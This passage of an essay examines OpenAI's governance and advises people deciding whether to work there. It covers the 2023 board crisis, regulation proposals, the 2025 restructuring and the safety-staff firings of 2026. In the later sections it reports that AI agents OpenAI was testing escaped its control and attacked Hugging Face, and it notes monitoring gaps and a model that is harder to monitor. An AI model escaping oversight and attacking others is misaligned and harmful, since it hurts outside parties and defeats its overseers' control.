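One possible reason the board lost is that the directors handled the firing badly. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought that they meant well and that their decision was wrong but not so unreasonable. He also thought that, even if firing Altman had been right, they owed the staff and everyone else affected a clear and convincing explanation, which they never gave. WilmerHale also criticized the process. The board might have won if it had questioned Altman first and then published its evidence.

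The structure might have worked if the board had made fewer mistakes, and this is a serious problem for anyone who treats November 2023 as a clean test of it. Still, a safeguard that works only if part-time directors make almost no mistakes is not reliable, and "reliably" is the word the article uses. Money also made the mistakes more damaging. Toner said on the podcast that some employees were about to make a lot from a planned sale of their shares, and Microsoft could offer jobs to everyone who left. She gave other motives too, such as loyalty to colleagues and fear of Altman, and nobody has shown how much each mattered.

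Another explanation is that the firing was about a personal breakdown of trust and had little to do with profit. WilmerHale's findings and much of the later testimony support this. After reading Sutskever's deposition, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) concluded in *OpenAI* that it "really was primarily a lying and management problem". Toner herself has said that the issue was trust. If this was the whole story, OpenAI is a poor example of profit defeating good intentions, because a chief executive can also mislead the directors of a charity with no investors.

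Profit explains little about why the directors stopped believing Altman, though some of the incidents did involve getting products out quickly. It explains much more about why his firing was reversed, because the people who could undo it had a great deal of money at stake. The argument in The Economist depends only on profit's role in the reversal. OpenAI's commercial and research aims did collide, and the commercial side had more leverage. A separate Lawfare article on OpenAI's structure goes too far, though, in calling that collision inevitable once the company had started to commercialise its work.

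OpenAI is also only one company. One failure is enough to refute the claim that a good structure guarantees good behaviour, but it cannot show how often such structures fail. Toner and McCauley try to make up for this by asserting that OpenAI was the most promising case.

### Would a regulator know any more?

Even if self-governance fails, regulation might fail too. City Journal argues for industry self-regulation and quotes a paper in which Gavoor writes that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". Toner's own story raises a more specific worry, which is that if OpenAI's directors could not find out what was happening despite having full legal control, a government official might do no better. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2024 hearing, was in much the same position as the board. He recalled that Altman had sat in his office and assured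 him that there would be safeguards.

Toner's testimony contains a fairly good answer. She told the senators that without independent audits they were "forced to rely on companies' own representations", and most of her proposals would get information from someone other than the chief executive. Developers of high-stakes systems would have to report their safety tests, internal uses of AI and any real-world incidents. Licensed auditors would examine material too confidential to publish. Employees would have legal protection when they reported safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover.

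These measures look useful when applied to the incidents at OpenAI. An auditor with access to the joint safety committee's records would not have had to rely on Altman's word for how many GPT-4 enhancements the committee had approved. An employee who knew that Microsoft had tested the model in India without approval would have had somewhere to report it. A chief executive who misleads his board mostly risks losing his job, but lying to a regulator can be a crime.

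Audits would have limits because, as Toner also told the senators, nobody had a scientifically grounded, agreed method for measuring the risks of AI models. An auditor could more easily check whether a company had followed its own procedures than whether those procedures made a model safe. Toner rejected AI companies' common argument that regulation should wait until the science matures, because the same companies kept building and selling more capable systems in the meantime. She wanted Congress to start with light measures that would let it notice problems, and to prepare stronger ones for later.

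There are also options between self-governance and direct regulation. Lawfare has described one, the system the United States uses to supervise stockbrokers. An industry body, FINRA, writes most of the conduct rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry. Minor rule changes take effect at once, though the commission has 60 days to reverse them, and major ones need approval first. A similar body for AI, backed by an outside authority, could keep up with the technology better than Congress can. But it would also let the leading companies help write their own rules, so its independence would depend heavily on how closely the government supervised it.

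### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring mainly changed who can act. Shreves writes in *AI Alignment Is a Governance Problem* that the company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests on safety matters, and that the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release.

This last power addresses a weakness of the old board, whose main recourse against a chief executive it distrusted was to fire him. Stopping a single release is much less drastic. But the committee has to hear about the release in time, and the old board did not hear about ChatGPT in time. The restructuring did little to give directors sources of information that the company's managers do not control. The new structure is therefore better than the one that failed in 2023, but it does not answer the argument in The Economist, because OpenAI is still restraining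 itself.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A month later, OpenAI and two independent research firms each published their findings (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This was a clear improvement on 2024, when the public had only OpenAI's summary of what WilmerHale found.

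But Forlini also listed matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed, and outside investigators depend on cooperation from people inside the company. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, OpenAI later dismissed the employee who had been the technical contact for METR, one of the evaluators involved. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is fair for incidents with no outside victim, but slightly overstated as a general claim, because a company that has been hacked can disclose the incident itself.

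Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that fears about cyberattacks had pushed the Trump administration into "improvised regulation" twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government can therefore act when it is alarmed enough, but Toner's proposals were meant to keep it informed before that point, which improvised measures do not do. In October, Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) still argued against the administration's preference for self-policing.

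The companies' position has moved closer to Toner and McCauley's. Axios reported that Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to test the most advanced models before the public can use them. Their support makes such a rule more likely to pass, but it also makes the article's warning about regulatory capture more pressing, because the companies whose models would be tested are now helping to design the tests.

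## What the account means for people deciding whether to work at OpenAI

Many people who take safety jobs at OpenAI hope to influence what the company builds and releases. They can do that only if accurate information reaches the people who can act on it, leaders keep their commitments, and staff can object without reprisal. Toner's account gives some reason to doubt all three conditions.

Her evidence is strongest on whether the board received accurate information. By her account, even if an engineer on the joint safety committee with Microsoft had reviewed the GPT-4 enhancements perfectly, Altman would still have told the directors the wrong result. Sutskever made a similar complaint about the level below the board. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he testified that an "environment where executives don’t have the correct information" is a poor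 one for reaching any grand goal.

Toner gives less evidence about commitments, mostly small promises Altman made to directors. Her evidence of reprisal is that Altman tried to remove her from the board after she published a paper he disliked, and she also claims that staff were afraid of him. A manager at OpenAI might not treat a junior researcher the way Altman treated his board.

### Why the staff wanted Altman back

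OpenAI's employees worked for Altman every day, and nearly all of them asked for his return, which is the obvious objection to Toner's account. On The TED AI Show, she attributed this partly to a false choice between Altman's return and the company's collapse, and partly to money, loyalty and fear. She thought the press had paid too little attention to the fear. She said people who had had terrible experiences with Altman were afraid to speak because he had retaliated against critics before and might soon be back in charge.

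*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* reproduces the staff letter. The signatories accused the directors of incompetence and of never providing written evidence, and they noted that Microsoft had promised a position to everyone. They did not write that Altman had been honest with the board, and most of them could not have known whether he had. Even those who signed sincerely were mainly judging how the directors had handled the firing.

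Some evidence also suggests that Altman's side shaped the choice. The Mendocino Voice reported that McCauley testified the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There’s been an evil coup." That is second-hand, and as Hartree says, it would be weird if Altman had not tried to give his side. Hartree also thinks the two options were real mainly because so many people had threatened to quit. The final deal was much closer to Altman's return than to collapse. Bret Taylor, whom the staff letter had suggested as a new director, became chairman.

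Hartree accepts that money, loyalty and fear were among employees' reasons for signing the letter supporting Altman. But to dismiss the letter altogether, Toner would have to show that these motives overrode whatever employees honestly thought of him, and she did not. Hartree concludes that their support is "only modest evidence that the board’s decision was wrong".

Later testimony suggests that the staff letter is even weaker evidence of Altman's honesty. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team preparing for the arrival of AGI, told the jury in Musk v. Altman that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever and Murati signed too, despite his memo against Altman and her own complaints about him. Fortune (2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.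 Lawyers chose these witnesses, so they are not a fair sample of the 700 people who signed, but they show that someone could distrust Altman and still sign.

Campbell's later experience matters more to a candidate than her signature on the letter. She joined in 2021, when OpenAI was "very research-focused", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, and she watched it turn towards products. After Altman's return, she worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. At the end of 2024, roughly a year after she signed the letter to hold OpenAI together, the company told her that it was dissolving her team, which ended the safety work she cared about. It offered the members other jobs, but about half left. Campbell also left, because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She conceded in court that Musk's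 own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety.

### What changed in 2024

Toner's interview came out during a very bad few weeks for OpenAI. In mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team they had led, which worked on keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. The company had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but press reports said it never delivered. The newsletter Transformer noted that by the week of the interview, Leike had joined Anthropic and employees were telling the Financial Times about internal disputes over leadership and safety. Not everyone saw the closure as a bad sign. Transformer also quoted the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who said that companies that succeed with safety "build it into the development process".

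Also in May, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI backed down within days. For a candidate, this is probably the most useful disclosure of the period because it rests on documents rather than memories of conversations. It also means that former employees' earlier silence was very poor evidence that they had left happy.

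On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop such agreements where they covered risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to directors and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. In July, Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, should take OpenAI off its job board. The charity kept listing some safety and security jobs at OpenAI, saying that good people in those roles could reduce risk.

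Toner caused very little of this. The resignations and Piper's reporting came before she spoke. The open letter came a week after the podcast, but its central complaint was about the exit agreements, and William Saunders, one of its signatories, had resigned months earlier. The people arguing over the job board could point to the broken promise on computing power and the exit agreements as well as her account.

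Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had worked for Altman for two years, also criticized him independently of Toner. During the crisis of November 2023, Irving wrote that Altman had always been nice to him but had "lied to me on various occasions" and had treated others worse. Hartree called this the most concerning testimony he had seen from a named source.

Hartree also wrote that Toner's interview left him slightly more favourable to Altman, but that he still took a "significantly dimmer view" of Altman than a month before, partly because of Piper's reporting and what Leike and another former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had revealed. He is one reader, but his case shows how easily someone could credit Toner with a change that other people caused. Hiring and retention figures could not separate these causes either, because the events from the resignations to the job-board dispute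 all happened within about seven weeks.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

The fear of reprisal that Toner described became relevant again around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI wrote that a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

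The three describe their firings differently. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." The stated reason for firing Wang was that she had read an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues say she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. Balesni was negotiating with other companies over keeping AI systems' reasoning readable to humans, and says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

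Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, recounts that OpenAI reportedly fired the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. The researchers deny giving confidential information to any outsider. The disappearing messages may help OpenAI's case, since a company with valuable secrets has good reason to dislike them, though people also use that setting out of habit.

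Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and nothing public shows that Altman made the decision. Like the old board in 2023, OpenAI has cited a loss of trust and given few details. Candidates can learn from either version that a safety employee who misjudges what may be shared with outsiders can lose the job at once, and that colleagues may never find out exactly what the mistake was. Korbak and colleagues say this has already made people at OpenAI afraid to speak.

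They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors.

### Staying away

People who advise against joining argue that insiders cannot correct the company. Toner and her colleagues had the legal power to fire the chief executive and used it, but he was reinstated within five days. By this argument, an employee without that power should expect to do worse.

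The evidence most damaging to OpenAI predates the Hugging Face attack. Constantin describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats say that two employees warned executives, months before the attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the employees did what safety staff are supposed to do and were right, but their warning did not help.

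Koch, who supports AI whistleblowers, and his co-authors add the example of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said he wanted to prevent a race towards AI systems that nobody can monitor. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it acknowledged was harder to monitor. Respected safety researchers might even do harm in such a company, by reassuring regulators and new recruits while changing little.

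This argument relies on a public record that probably makes insiders look less effective than they are. Warnings that executives ignored tend to come out after something goes wrong, but a warning that stopped a bad release would rarely make the news.

### Joining

The opposite view is that OpenAI will keep building advanced AI no matter who turns down its job offers, and that if everyone troubled by Toner's account stays away, people who are less troubled by it will make the decisions.

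Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, acted on something like this view in September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make this risk acceptable. But he thought a developer could do a lot on its own by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risk, and that OpenAI could "significantly reduce risk" if it rose to the occasion. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

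Christiano's reasoning applies only partly to an ordinary employee, who doesn't have his committee's power to halt a model's release. He also wrote three weeks before the dismissals became public, and the three researchers addressed their letter to his committee, among other bodies. Like Toner, he will need employees who are willing to tell him things, which is a reason for safety-minded people to work at OpenAI.

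Employees have some collective power. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 people at OpenAI signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and count the work with outside investigators on the Hugging Face attack among their proudest achievements. By late October, OpenAI had also paused training and testing of its most capable models, though it is unclear how much staff pressure contributed.

Toner's account should make a candidate sceptical of any plan that relies on privately persuading OpenAI's leaders, or on leaders passing a warning upwards. It matters much less for research that the company will publish, because outsiders can use that work whatever the chief executive tells his board. The argument for joining is weak for jobs that mainly make the models more capable, since doing those jobs well speeds up what the candidate is worried about. Someone who could afford to lose the salary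 and shares is also in a better position to object.

### Questions to ask any AI company

Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". A candidate can apply the same standard before signing, preferably by getting answers in writing and checking them with people who have left.

- Can the people who carry out safety reviews report to the directors themselves? Toner's board had only Altman's word for what the joint committee had approved.
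- Who can decide that a model does not need a review, and do the reviewers see that decision in writing? With GPT-4 Turbo, Murati had only Altman's account of what the lawyers had decided.
- How much computing power did the company promise this team last year, and how much did the team get? The superalignment team reportedly never received its promised share.
- What will I have to sign when I leave, and could refusing cost me shares I have already earned? OpenAI's departing employees faced that threat until May 2024.
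- What may I tell an outside evaluator, and who will confirm it in writing if I am unsure? Korbak says he lost his job over conversations that were part of it.
- When did an employee's objection last delay a release, and may I speak to that person? Two employees reportedly warned OpenAI about its monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, and executives put the schedule first.
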